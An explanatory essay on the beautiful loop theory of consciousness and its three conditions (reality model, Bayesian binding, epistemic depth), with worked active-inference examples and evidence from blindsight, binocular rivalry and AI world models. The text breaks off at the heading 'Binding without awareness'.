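# The beautiful loop theory of consciousness: reality model, Bayesian binding and epistemic depth as joint conditions for awareness

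## Active inference and the question the theory tries to answer

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025) set out the beautiful loop theory of consciousness in *A beautiful loop*. Ruben Laukkonen is a cognitive scientist who studies meditation and insight. Karl Friston is a neuroscientist at University College London whose work is the source of most of the theory's mathematics. Shamil Chandaria works on artificial intelligence and computational neuroscience. They propose three conditions for awareness in the most basic sense, meaning that there is something it is like to be a system, whether or not the system has any concept of itself. First, the system must run a single model of its world, body and self, called the reality model. Second, rival interpretations of the same input must compete to enter that model, and only those that fit together and reduce uncertainty over the long run get in.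 This is called Bayesian binding. Third, the system must share its beliefs back through itself, so that the reality model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists. This is called epistemic depth, and they express it formally by adding a hyper-model, a further layer of inference that tracks how much confidence every other layer deserves.

### Beliefs, errors and free energy

The theory's vocabulary comes from active inference, the view that perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between a system's model and its sensory input. In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview with Jake Eaton for the magazine *Asterisk*, Laukkonen introduces the idea through a practical problem. An organism has to keep its insides in order, but the world beyond its boundary reaches it only as noisy impressions on separate places such as the eyes, skin and gut. The brain gets around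 this by predicting its own input and then dealing only with the errors. The resulting picture of the world need not be accurate as long as it is good enough to keep the body alive.

The predictions come from a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce the system's sensory input. The model has two parts. The prior, p(s), gives the probability of each hidden state of the world, s, before the observation, o, arrives. The likelihood, p(o|s), gives the probability of the observation if the state were s. Their product is the joint probability, p(o, s). After an observation, Bayes' rule converts the prior into a posterior, p(s|o), the probability of each state given the observation. In this literature, "belief" means a probability distribution of this sort and doesn't imply conviction or awareness. A population of neurons or a chip can encode one.

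Causes in the world are nested (a stroke belongs to a letter, the letter to a word), so the models have levels. Each level takes the conclusions of the level below as its data and gets its prior from the level above. Hohwy and Seth (2020), in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates*, give another reason for the hierarchy. The world's statistics change over time, so a system also needs expectations about its expectations, including about when to drop outdated parts of the model. They add that messages in the cortex often skip levels, so the hierarchy shouldn't be pictured as a neat stack.

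How far an error should move a belief depends on its precision, the inverse of variance. An error that arises in fog should count for less than the same error in daylight. The brain has to estimate these weights too, and researchers in this tradition identify attention with that weighting. Rorot (2021), in *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, gives an example from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. A viewer sees a picture of an aeroplane, then the same picture with mud splashes across it and one engine missing. The splashes are a strong signal and get high precision, so the brain settles on the guess "same photo, something on top". The missing engine can gain enough precision for the viewer to notice it only after that guess has accounted for the splashes.

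Exact Bayesian updating is usually out of reach, because it requires a sum over every state the world might be in. The system therefore holds an approximate posterior, q(s), and improves it by lowering a quantity it can compute, the variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here q(s) is the current belief about the hidden state, p(o, s) is the generative model's joint probability for the observation and the state, ln is the natural logarithm, and E_q is the average over all states, weighted by their probability under q. F can be rewritten as the distance between q(s) and the true posterior, plus the surprise, −ln p(o). Surprise is a statistical term for how improbable the observation was under the model. The distance can't be negative, so F is never lower than the surprise, and the two are equal only when q(s) equals the true posterior.

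That rearrangement shows why a system should lower F but not how it can, because it contains the true posterior, which the system doesn't have. In *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024) give a usable form, in which F equals complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well the belief accounts for the observation. A system that maximized only accuracy would fit every random fluctuation in its data and have to revise its model constantly.

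### A thermometer, worked through

A small example shows the machinery running. It is standard arithmetic for bell-curve distributions, here purely as an illustration, and nothing in it is special to the beautiful loop theory. Suppose the prior for a room's temperature is 20 degrees with a precision of 1, and a thermometer reads 26 degrees with a precision of 3. The posterior mean is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

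(1 × 20 + 3 × 26) / (1 + 3) = 98 / 4 = 24.5 degrees

The estimate moves three quarters of the way towards the reading because the reading accounts for three quarters of the total precision. The posterior's precision is 4, so the system is more certain than it would be with either source alone. If the two precisions are swapped, the same prior and reading give 21.5 degrees, a difference of three degrees due to precision alone.

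Whyte and colleagues derive a rule by which simple neuron-like units could reach this answer step by step. The estimate s changes at a rate of 3 × (26 − s) + 1 × (20 − s), the sum of two prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision. At 20 degrees the rate is 18, so the estimate rises. At 24.5 the thermometer's term is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and the prior's is 1 × (−4.5) = −4.5, so they cancel and the estimate stops changing. Free energy, leaving out constant terms, is 54 at 20 degrees, 18 at 26, and 13.5 at 24.5, its lowest value.

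Another way to remove the error is to open a window until the thermometer reads 20. This is the "active" part of active inference. Hohwy and Seth describe bodily movement in the same way, with predictions about a limb's future position going down to the reflex arcs, which move the limb until the predicted sensation arrives. Planning needs a related quantity, expected free energy, which concerns future observations. It is low for plans likely to bring about preferred outcomes and for plans that reduce uncertainty, such as switching on the light in a dark room.

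### A theory for consciousness science

A cheap chip could run the thermometer calculation, including the window, and few people would call it aware. Hohwy and Seth make this point more generally about predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference. They see it as an account of what brains do overall, not a theory of consciousness, and it could stand just as well if nobody had ever raised the subject of consciousness. In Friston's most general formulation, the mathematics covers any system that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium. That almost certainly includes things that aren't conscious, such as viruses, and Hohwy and Seth allow that it may include everything. The mathematics therefore can't by itself distinguish conscious systems from the rest.

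Hohwy and Seth regard this neutrality as an advantage. Researchers looking for the neural correlates of consciousness may find a region that becomes active whenever people see a face without knowing why that region is involved rather than another. A theory of brain function with independent support can help researchers interpret that activity. In a separate 2020 piece, Seth and Hohwy asked for "theories for consciousness science, perhaps more so than theories of consciousness", which is the source of the "for, not of" label. They still think it likely that some parts of predictive processing will become an explanation of consciousness, once researchers work out which parts apply specifically to conscious creatures. Their candidates include explicit modelling of what would happen under different actions, and models that reach far ahead in time.

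Laukkonen concedes most of this in the *Asterisk* interview. He thinks active inference has done very well at describing human experience and experimental results, but less well so far at explaining consciousness. In his view, it still needs to explain why there is something it is like to experience a coherent reality, and why only some of the brain's processing reaches experience. So he and his co-authors asked what conditions, stated within active inference, would be necessary for an explanation. They propose Bayesian binding to explain what gets into experience, and epistemic depth to explain why there is any knowing of it. Hohwy and Seth had asked for this kind of narrowing. They also think the framework is unusually good at connecting brain processes with the qualities of experience, so the criticism Eaton attributed to them when questioning Laukkonen, that active inference can't explain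 why experiences have the particular qualities they have, isn't really theirs.

The strength of the claim about the three conditions is less clear. Laukkonen calls them necessary. In the published abstract, Laukkonen and colleagues describe them as "implying" that active inference can model consciousness. Neither wording means that every system meeting the conditions is aware. Necessary conditions can rule out awareness in the thermometer chip, but only sufficient conditions could establish that a system is aware.

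Rorot had already listed nine Bayesian accounts of consciousness in 2021, and some of them anticipate parts of the loop. Stephen Fleming's account adds a variable to the generative model that represents whether one is aware of anything at all, separate from the variables for what one perceives. Whyte and colleagues, including Friston, Seth and Hohwy, propose that a belief is conscious when it changes slowly enough and is precise enough to inform a choice between alternative actions. They take this to be necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, but are agnostic about very different systems. Their criterion doesn't require a hyper-model or a model that contains knowledge of its own existence.

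So Friston has co-authored two different answers within about a year. They don't contradict each other, since the leaner paper is explicitly a minimal starting point, but they do suggest that the mathematics of active inference doesn't entail the loop. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge this about their own criterion, which they present as an inference to the best explanation rather than a consequence of the equations. The extra conditions of the beautiful loop theory need the same kind of independent support.

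### From preprint to journal

Laukkonen and Chandaria wrote the original paper in nearly a month of full-time work. By Laukkonen's account, they began with what they most trusted in the science and in their own meditation practice. After four weeks their model collapsed, and they almost gave up before rebuilding the paper from the pieces that still seemed useful. They posted it as a preprint in 2024. Friston then joined as an author, and they posted new versions on 11 March, 16 June and 6 August 2025. *Neuroscience and Biobehavioral Reviews* published the article that September.

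The definition of epistemic depth changed between versions of *A beautiful loop*. The early preprint defined it as the "reflexive sharing of the world model throughout the system" ("world model" is the abstract's term for the reality model) and called the whole proposal Epistemic Depth Theory. By the June 2025 version, the definition had become "recurrent sharing of the Bayesian beliefs", the abstract included the hyper-model, and the theory had its present name. Laukkonen credits Friston's help for the hyper-model.

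The new phrase is easier to turn into equations. Bayesian beliefs are posteriors, and active inference already has rules for passing them around, whereas it isn't obvious what it would mean to send an entire world model back into the system that produces it. But levels in any hierarchical model of this kind routinely exchange signals in both directions, so "recurrent sharing" on its own also describes many systems that were not designed to be aware. The distinction between those systems and aware ones then depends largely on the words "throughout the system" and on whatever the hyper-model adds. In the interview Laukkonen still explains the loop in the older way, as the reality model feeding back into the hierarchy that generates it.

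### Awareness and self-consciousness

Through all these revisions, the authors maintained that epistemic depth is distinct from self-consciousness, which is awareness of oneself as a particular subject with a particular body and past. They base the distinction on the claim that the world model knows itself "non-locally", meaning that the knowing belongs to the model as a whole rather than to a part that represents the self. They call the continuous gathering of evidence for this knowing "field-evidencing".

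The distinction is easy to miss in ordinary language. Laukkonen describes the loop as a sense of "I know that I know", which sounds like a person reflecting on their own mind. *Awareness of being*, a modelling paper on mindfulness and mind-wandering, describes the theory as saying that a world model comes to contain knowledge of its own capacity for cognition. That is much closer to thinking about one's thinking than the abstract's "knowledge that it exists".

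Laukkonen's best illustration is the psychedelic experience. He points out that a drug can radically change someone's whole model of reality while awareness remains. If he is right, awareness can't depend on the model having any particular content, including a stable sense of self. The evidence comes from people who could remember and report their own experience afterwards, so it doesn't show that awareness survives the loss of every trace of self. It does fit his view of the self as one part of the reality model, along with the body, memories and the surrounding world.

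## The first condition: one model of the world

If the self is only one part of the reality model, the other parts must supply everything else a person can experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long report on AI consciousness that Laukkonen co-authored, takes this literally. In the view it describes, people experience their own internal model and live inside it. The self-model within it represents a single entity that owns its parts, directs attention and persists through time. The reality model also represents the future. Laukkonen recalls that when he was diagnosed with cancer in 2023, a future he had been assuming without noticing collapsed, and the foundations of his reality felt shaky.

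"Model" can mean the generative model, which includes standing knowledge of what dogs look and sound like, or the posterior, such as the current estimate that there's a dog behind the gate. *Locus Coeruleus tracking of prediction errors optimises cognitive flexibility*, a modelling paper in the same tradition, uses the word for both. People know far more about dogs than they experience at any moment, so the current estimate is the better candidate for the contents of experience. This fits Laukkonen's account, in which learned beliefs combine with the errors in the incoming signal to produce posteriors, which are the contents of the reality model. When someone glimpses brown fur through a gate, the guess "dog" predicts ears, legs and a certain way of moving. Lower levels send back whatever doesn't fit, and the guess changes until the errors are small. The person then sees a whole dog, although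 the gate hides half of it.

According to the theory's published abstract, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Friston’s Free-Energy Principle and Active Inference*, the world model "determines what can be known or acted upon", a range called the epistemic field. The model sets this range because Bayesian inference can only redistribute probability among states the model already includes. A thermometer chip whose only hidden variable is temperature can't infer that its sensor is broken, so from a faulty reading of 60 degrees it infers that the room is very hot. Planning has the same limit, because a system compares plans by their predicted consequences, and a consequence missing from the model can't favour one plan over another.

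Taken literally, though, "acted upon" is too strong, because pupils shrink in bright light without needing a model of the world. The claim is more plausible for actions a person chooses.

### One model or several

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), an independent paper that uses the theory as a test case, describes this condition as a "unified generative world model" that includes perception, action and the body's own dynamics. "Unified" still needs a definition, and a natural one from probability theory is that the system has a single joint distribution over the causes of its input, so that evidence about one cause changes its beliefs about others.

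This example has two hidden causes: whether a dog is there and whether a sound is a bark. The numbers are invented, and the arithmetic is ordinary probability theory.

| | The sound is a bark | The sound is something else |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is there | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| No dog is there | 0.08 | 0.72 |

Before any evidence, the probability of a bark is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. If the system then sees a dog clearly enough to be certain, only the top row is still possible, and the probability of a bark rises to 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.8. An unmistakable bark would also raise the probability of a dog, from 0.20 to 0.16 / 0.24, or about 0.67.

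A system could instead have two separate models, one for sights and one for sounds. The first gives a dog a probability of 0.20 and the second gives a bark 0.24, as in the joint table. When the dog appears, the sound model still gives a bark 0.24. Then a muffled noise arrives that is twice as probable if it's a bark as if it's anything else. The joint model raises the probability of a bark to 0.89, but the separate sound model raises it only to 0.39. The system with separate models therefore rates the noise as probably not a bark, even though its sight model gives the dog a probability of 1.

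A standard quantity called mutual information measures the difference:

I = Σ p(d, b) log₂ [p(d, b) / (p(d) p(b))]

Here d and b are the possible answers about the dog and the bark, and the sum runs over all four cells. The sum is about 0.28 bits for the table and zero for the separate models.

This makes unity a matter of degree, which is a problem if it is to serve as a condition. Two unrelated models can always be written as one joint distribution by multiplying their probabilities, so requiring a joint distribution excludes nothing. A model is unified only to the extent that its variables depend on each other, and the abstract doesn't give a minimum level of dependence.

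A system's beliefs can also be simpler than its generative model. Many practical implementations store one belief about the dog and another about the sound, and use each to update the other. Seeing the dog still raises the probability of a bark to 0.8. But when both are uncertain, the stored beliefs can't represent that the two are likely to be true together or false together. This leaves open whether the system has one model or two interacting ones. If the contents of experience are posteriors, it seems more natural to look for unity in the beliefs than in the generative model, and that is the more demanding requirement.

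Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, give a joint distribution of this kind for an agent and its surroundings. Their posterior is q(s, e), where s is the agent's states and e is the environment's. Their generative model includes the factor p(s|e), which makes the agent's state depend on the environment's, much as the bark depends on the dog. They use it to propose AI systems that don't treat themselves as fundamentally separate from everyone else, rather than to define unity for the theory of consciousness. It still shows how one distribution can include a body and a world without the system confusing them.

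The free-energy mathematics does not require a single reality model. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* also starts from the free-energy principle, but treats each component of a complex agent as an agent itself, coping with its own immediate environment. The single reality model is therefore a hypothesis about aware systems that needs its own evidence.

### What a single model explains

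The hypothesis explains well why we experience a world rather than sensory signals. The model contains estimates of what causes those signals, so people hear a dog, not fluctuations in air pressure. The hypothesis also suggests why the model doesn't feel like a model. Laukkonen says that for the average person the reality model simply is the universe, and that a threat to it feels like a threat to the organism.

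Dreams also fit this condition, because Laukkonen describes the reality model as always online and mostly generated from the top down, which would allow it to continue when the senses contribute very little. In the thermometer example, lowering the reading's precision from 3 to 0.01 moves the estimate from 24.5 to 20.06 degrees, almost entirely determined by the prior. A dreaming brain could likewise keep producing posteriors about places and people almost entirely from its priors. This is inferred from how the model works rather than from sleep research.

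People seem to spend part of the night without any experience, yet they wake up still knowing what dogs are. If the reality model really is always online, it was running during that time, so running it isn't enough for awareness. If it stopped, the theory has to explain what running the model involves beyond storing it. Laukkonen attributes the loss of consciousness under anaesthesia to a breakdown in the sharing of information across the brain. That explanation relies on epistemic depth, so the reality model alone doesn't explain the loss.

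Laukkonen's wording can hide this. In the interview he calls the first condition a "generative, phenomenal, unified reality model" and says this model is a person's conscious experience. "Phenomenal" means that there is something it is like to have it. A model defined as phenomenal would therefore be sufficient for awareness by definition, and would explain nothing. To test the condition fairly, we have to drop that word and consider unified generative models as such. Laukkonen and his co-authors claim only that such a model is necessary, so the other two conditions have to explain whatever it doesn't.

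### Blindsight

People with damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals enter the cortex, often report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Some of them can still make good guesses about what is there. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the classic experiments by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues on a patient known as DB. When DB guessed where a light had flashed, his guesses matched its location weakly if he moved his eyes to the spot, but very clearly if he reached for it with a finger. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance.

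Animals can do much more. In *Phenomenal consciousness*, Nicholas Humphrey describes his work with Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex Weiskrantz had removed. Helen seemed completely blind a year after the operation, but seven years later she was running around an arena, avoiding obstacles and picking peanuts off the floor.

Researchers dispute whether patients like DB lack awareness. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a brain haemorrhage. They flashed a triangle, a circle or a square, and asked GR whether she had seen it and which shape it was. On 33 trials in the blind area, she reported seeing 7 shapes and named 6 correctly. She reported not seeing the other 26 but still named 12 correctly, where guessing would give about 9.

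The researchers count this as blindsight, but 12 out of 26 is weak evidence by itself, because guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight. When they replaced the yes-or-no question with four options (not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image and clear image), GR's accuracy rose with the clarity she reported, in the blind area as well as in the healthy one. Her earlier "seen" answers had corresponded roughly to "clear image" alone. Overgaard and colleagues conclude that GR had degraded conscious vision and had been too strict about reporting it. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, found a similar pattern in another patient, SL, who no longer appeared to have unconscious vision once they used a graded scale.

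A high bar for reporting can't easily explain everything, though. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, had two monkeys with damage on one side choose where a target was and, in a separate task, indicate whether there was one. They measured sensitivity in a way that doesn't depend on willingness to answer yes. The monkeys were more sensitive when choosing a location than when detecting a target. This difference didn't appear with faint targets on the healthy side, so it doesn't look like an effect of ordinary dim vision. But a monkey's detection response is only indirect evidence about its experience.

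In *The nature of blindsight*, Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022) review a patient known as GY, who did well when he had to respond to what was in his blind field but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite answer, such as "right" for an arrow pointing left. Patients probably differ. All eight patients covered in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* reported at least occasional vision or some non-visual sensation in the blind field, four of them on more than 10% of trials and four on fewer.

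Suppose GY's blind-field vision really is unconscious. If the visual information is in his reality model, then being in the model isn't enough for experience. If it's outside, then people can act on information their reality model doesn't contain, contrary to the plain reading of the abstract. The best option for the theory is to place the information outside and take "acted upon" to mean flexible, chosen action. Derrien and colleagues describe visual pathways that bypass the primary visual cortex and can support pointing and eye movements. GY's failure to reverse his answers is also what one would expect if the information could drive a particular response without being available to the rest of the model.

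In any case, GY is aware of many other things. Researchers can use blindsight to test whether a particular piece of information needs to be in the reality model to guide behaviour, but not to show that a unified model can exist without awareness. That would require a whole system that has such a model and apparently no awareness at all.

### Agents that learn world models

For artificial agents, *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, defines a world model by its function, which is to predict the next state from the current state and an action. An agent can feed each prediction back into the model to generate an imagined sequence of events, then use such sequences to compare actions before taking any.

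One system they cite is the 2025 version of Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. Its world model compresses what the agent observes into a compact internal state, then predicts how that state will change and what reward will follow. A separate network learns to choose actions by training on these predicted sequences. Chu and colleagues report that agents trained this way can match or beat agents without a world model in Atari games, continuous control tasks and Minecraft.

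Dreamer's model seems to have much of what the first condition requires. It represents the agent's surroundings and the consequences of acting in them, and it can run for a while without input, somewhat as a dream does. Few people would call Dreamer aware, which suggests that a world model is not sufficient for awareness. But this evidence is only as strong as the intuition behind it, because nobody has an independent test for awareness in machines.

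One possible reply is that Dreamer doesn't meet the other two conditions. Chandaria and colleagues argue roughly this about current AI systems, which they think arguably already have something like a world model. For them, the more pertinent question is whether the systems have enough recursion. This reply is consistent with the theory, but it means that a world model is no longer what separates aware systems from the rest. It also requires a demanding definition of recursion, since Dreamer already feeds each predicted state into its next prediction.

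Another reply is that these models are less unified than they look. In Dreamer, the network that chooses actions is outside the world model, whereas a person's reality model includes the person acting. Chu and colleagues point out that the world model is only one component of a full agent, alongside memory, tools and reflection. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues note that it is disputed whether large language models have a world model at all, since they may lack causal understanding.

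This reply suggests an experiment in which researchers give one component new evidence and check whether beliefs elsewhere in the agent change, as the probability of a bark did when the dog appeared. But the reply does little to show that unity is sufficient for awareness. The four-cell dog table already has the formal kind of unity, and an engineer could add the agent's body, memory and habits of choice to the same joint distribution. It's hard to see why adding more cells would make the table aware.

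## The second condition: how inferences compete and are bound together

A joint model alone doesn't select one interpretation. The dog table gives some probability to every combination of dog and bark, but a person hears either a bark or something else. The theory's second condition, Bayesian binding, concerns the step from many possible interpretations to one experienced scene.

In the *Asterisk* interview, Laukkonen says an interpretation has to beat its rivals on confidence and cohere with the reality model that is already running. Without that coherence, he says, people couldn't understand what their senses receive. He also thinks this condition is easy to test, unlike the loop.

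### A flash and a sound

Ventriloquism shows the process on a small scale. The audience sees the puppet's mouth move and hears the voice coming from there. *Direct eye gaze enhances the ventriloquism effect* explains that plain flashes also shift the apparent position of bursts of noise, so the illusion doesn't need a face or a voice. The brain can interpret the flash and the noise as coming from one source or from two, and these interpretations compete.

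The calculation below uses a standard model of causal inference and invented numbers, purely as an illustration. A flash appears straight ahead, at 0 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A sound seems to come from 4 degrees to the right, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The prior for source positions is centred on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the prior probability that the flash and sound share a source is 0.5.

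Under both interpretations, the flash reading has a variance of 10² + 1² = 101 and the sound reading has a variance of 10² + 3² = 109. If there is one source, its position moves both readings together, so they have a covariance of 100. If there are two, the covariance is 0. The probability density of the pair of readings is then

p = exp(−Q/2) / (2π√D)

where D = 101 × 109 − covariance², and Q measures how badly the readings fit the interpretation. With the flash at 0 and the sound at x degrees, Q = 101x²/D.

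| | One source | Two sources |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1,009 | 11,009 |
| Q, sound at 4 degrees | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| Density, sound at 4 degrees | 0.00225 | 0.00141 |
| Q, sound at 10 degrees | 10.01 | 0.92 |
| Density, sound at 10 degrees | 0.000034 | 0.00096 |

The equal priors cancel, so the probability of a common source is 0.00225 / (0.00225 + 0.00141), or about 0.61. With the sound at 10 degrees, the probability falls to about 0.03.

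At 4 degrees the one-source interpretation wins because it is simpler, even though it fits worse (its Q is higher). It has only one position to explain, so it concentrates its probability on readings that are close together. Before the misfit is counted, this gives it an advantage of √(11,009/1,009), or 3.3 to 1. The misfit cancels that advantage when the sound is about 5.1 degrees away. Free energy measures this same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. The lowest free energy each interpretation can reach is minus the logarithm of its density, which at 4 degrees is 6.10 for one source and 6.56 for two.

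Precision then determines where the person hears the sound. If there is one source, the best estimate of its position weights the flash by 1, the sound by 1/9 and the prior by 1/100. The estimate is 0.4 degrees, close to the flash. If there are two sources, the estimate for the sound is 3.7 degrees. Precision also affects whether the signals bind. If the flash is blurred, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the probability of a common source for a sound at 10 degrees rises from 0.03 to 0.35, because the flash's position is now too uncertain to clearly conflict with the sound's.

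But the winner has to be the more probable interpretation, which isn't always the more precise one. Laukkonen says the winning inferences are those with the highest precision, which he describes as their expected likelihood of being true, but these are different quantities. With the sharp flash, the one-source interpretation always gives the more precise position for the sound (a precision of 1.12 against 0.12), even at 10 degrees, where it is almost certainly wrong. A system that chose by precision alone would therefore bind every sound to every flash.

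Coherence with the current reality model can enter this calculation through the prior. Someone watching a ventriloquist might already be 99% sure that voice and mouth go together, which makes the probability of a common source at 10 degrees 0.78 instead of 0.03. The winning inference then shapes later ones, because the posterior from one moment becomes the prior for the next. If the sources are placed anew each time but produce the same readings as the first pair (0 and 4 degrees), the probability of a common source rises from 0.61 to 0.72 after the second pair and to 0.80 after the third.

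### What "long-term uncertainty" adds

The free energy in that example concerns input that has already arrived, whereas Laukkonen and colleagues say that the winning inferences "coherently reduce long-term uncertainty". The natural way to make "long-term" precise is through expected free energy, the quantity used for planning. For a plan π, Whyte and colleagues split it into three terms:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

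Risk is the gap between the observations the system expects under the plan and the ones it prefers. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the system knew the true state of the world. Novelty is how much the system would learn from the plan about the parameters of its own model, such as how reliably a certain sight indicates a certain object. The system favours plans with a low G.

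Suppose the person, still 61% sure there is one source, can either peer into the dark or switch on a lamp to count the sources. Peering gives the right count half the time, and the lamp gives it 95% of the time. The person has no preference about the answer and nothing to learn about the parameters. Peering has an ambiguity of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and no risk, so its G is 0.69. The lamp has an ambiguity of 0.20 and a risk of 0.02. The risk arises because the person is more likely to see one source than two with the lamp on, and a system without preferences treats any departure from even odds as risk. The lamp has the lower G, 0.22, so it is the better plan.

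This mathematics doesn't quite match the theory's claim, because G ranks plans, while the abstract is about inferences, such as the belief that there is "one source". Attention could close the gap, since active inference treats directing attention as an action. An interpretation would then win partly because attending to the evidence for it is a good plan. The awkward consequence is that people's preferences should affect what they see if G determines which interpretation wins, because risk depends on what the system prefers. Whyte and colleagues accept this, and it gives them a testable prediction about what happens when each eye sees a different image.

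### Two images, one experience

Binocular rivalry is one of the most direct ways psychology has to observe competing interpretations. An experimenter shows one image to the left eye and a different one to the right. People usually see one image at a time, with brief periods of mixture, and the two alternate even though the images stay the same.

*The face inversion effect in opponent-stimulus rivalry* describes an experiment by Logothetis and colleagues, who used flickering displays and suddenly swapped the images between the eyes. People kept seeing the same image after the swap, so the competition in that display was between patterns rather than between the eyes. There is also evidence of some competition at lower, eye-specific levels. Both findings fit a hierarchical model, in which rival interpretations can exist at every level.

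Thomas Parr and colleagues built an active inference model of rivalry in 2019, and Whyte and colleagues rebuilt it to test it further. The agent holds a belief about what each eye is seeing and can attend to one eye at a time. Input from the attended eye is informative, with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3 for the two possible observations, while input from the other eye is uninformative, at 0.5 each. The agent also assumes that an unattended image may change. With the setting they used, it gives the image a probability of about 0.69 of staying the same at each step. An agent that starts certain is therefore 69% sure after one step, 57% after two and 53% after three. As this uncertainty grows, the agent expects to learn more by attending to the neglected eye, and eventually it switches to that eye.

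The model reproduces two of Levelt's laws, which are established regularities in how long each image is seen. Weakening one image makes the other last much longer, while the weakened image's own periods shorten only a little. Weakening both slows the alternation. These results were already known, so reproducing them is modest support. The prediction about preferences is riskier. When the researchers attached a reward to one image, the model was biased towards it at equal strength, and weakening that image cancelled the bias, contrary to the usual law. The researchers say that active inference would be seriously challenged if real rivalry showed no such trade-off between reward and information.

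Attention seems to matter. According to *Dichoptic vision in the absence of attention*, when people withdraw attention from rival images, the brain appears to process both equally, and electrical signatures of both are present at once. The protocol *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes two experiments to test the active inference account of changes in conscious content against two other theories.

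Parr's group applied the same model to Troxler fading, in which an object at the edge of vision disappears while a person stares at a fixed point, even though no second image competes with it. In the model, the agent can't look at the object, so its belief about that place drifts towards even odds, and the researchers assume that experience requires a precise belief. This suggests that losing precision can be enough to remove something from experience. Someone who thinks competition is necessary could reply that "nothing there" is always a rival, but then "competition" covers every case in which a belief changes.

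None of these models tests coherence with a whole reality model. The simulated agent has only a few beliefs, about two images and where its attention is. The simulations support the idea that precision and expected information guide competition between inferences, but many active inference theories share that idea, and the simulations leave the distinctive part of Bayesian binding largely untested.

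### The older binding problem

Neuroscientists used the word "binding" long before this theory. Different parts of the visual system respond to colour, shape and motion, yet people see these features together, as a red square moving left. The need to bind features is clearest when there are two objects. A red square and a blue circle have the same colours and shapes as a blue square and a red circle, so a list of features would be the same for both scenes.

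The flash-and-sound calculation suggests that a system could decide which features to bind by checking whether a common cause explains them better than separate causes do. Redness and squareness at the same place, moving together, are far more probable if there is one object than if there are two that happen to coincide. The system would still need a way to store the result. Like the separate beliefs about the dog and the sound, one belief about colours and another about shapes would lose the information that binding is meant to keep. The system would need variables for whole objects, each with its own colour and shape.

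One established answer is recurrent processing theory, which Chandaria and colleagues summarize. On this theory, a first sweep of signals up the visual hierarchy extracts features without any experience of them. Experience begins when signals returning from higher areas to lower ones bind those features into a coherent whole. A predictive hierarchy also settles on an interpretation through this kind of feedback, so the two accounts are easy to combine.

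Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, gives binding a larger role. He argues that ordinary predictive processing runs many inferences in parallel and has no mechanism for picking out the few that a person experiences at any moment. He proposes that the system detects large prediction errors that occur together and persist, though this proposal has not yet been simulated. If a red thing, a loud noise and a car shape all appear unexpectedly on the left, the system creates a new cause, "the car", that predicts all three. It may do the same for a tree on the right, then join the car and the tree under a single cause that represents the whole present moment. In this proposal, the features bound this way are the contents of consciousness.

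Aksyuk's rule selects what the existing model failed to predict, while Laukkonen's selects what coheres with it. Something can satisfy both rules, as when an unexpected car still fits into a coherent street. Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen (2014), in *Breaking continuous flash suppression*, review a method that could help to distinguish the rules. Researchers hide an image from awareness and time how long it takes to become visible. Some studies compare images that match information the viewer already has with images that don't. If coherence decides what enters awareness, the matching images should tend to appear sooner.

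### A threshold or a matter of degree

Laukkonen calls this condition a "threshold for consciousness", but the flash-and-sound example has no obvious place for one. At 4 degrees, the system assigns a probability of 0.61 to one source and 0.39 to two. If it picks the more probable interpretation, the person hears the sound at 0.4 degrees. If it averages the two, weighted by their probabilities, the person hears it at about 1.7 degrees. Near 5.1 degrees, where the interpretations are equally probable, the perceived location would jump from 0.5 to 4.7 degrees if the system picked one, but move smoothly if it averaged them.

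*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) shows how to add a threshold. An agent keeps its full model until the evidence for a simpler one passes a set level, then replaces its beliefs with an average over the rival models. If the level is 16 natural log units, the best model is at least 8.9 million times more probable than the others, so averaging is practically the same as choosing the best model. The evidence from the flash and sound reaches only 0.47 units. However, the modellers choose the level, and according to the paper, the agent could still reach a conclusion too early.

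Whyte and colleagues argue that there is no hard threshold for access to consciousness, and that the point at which a belief can be reported varies with the task. An earlier model by Whyte and Ryan Smith shows why reports can still look all-or-none. It has a lower level that follows the stimulus and a slower upper level that determines the report. As the researchers gradually raised the precision of the stimulus, reports of seeing it rose steeply instead of steadily.

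A later version included trials on which the model had no report to make. On those trials, activity at the upper level dropped and a late brain-wave-like response disappeared, but the belief at that level was still strong enough for a report nearly every time. So part of the apparent threshold may come from the act of reporting. GR's graded vision in her blind area also suggests that entry is graded. Rivalry looks abrupt, but its alternatives largely exclude each other, which isn't true of a faint shape or a distant sound. The evidence fits graded entry better, which would make "only the inferences that win" too sharp a description.

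### Binding without awareness

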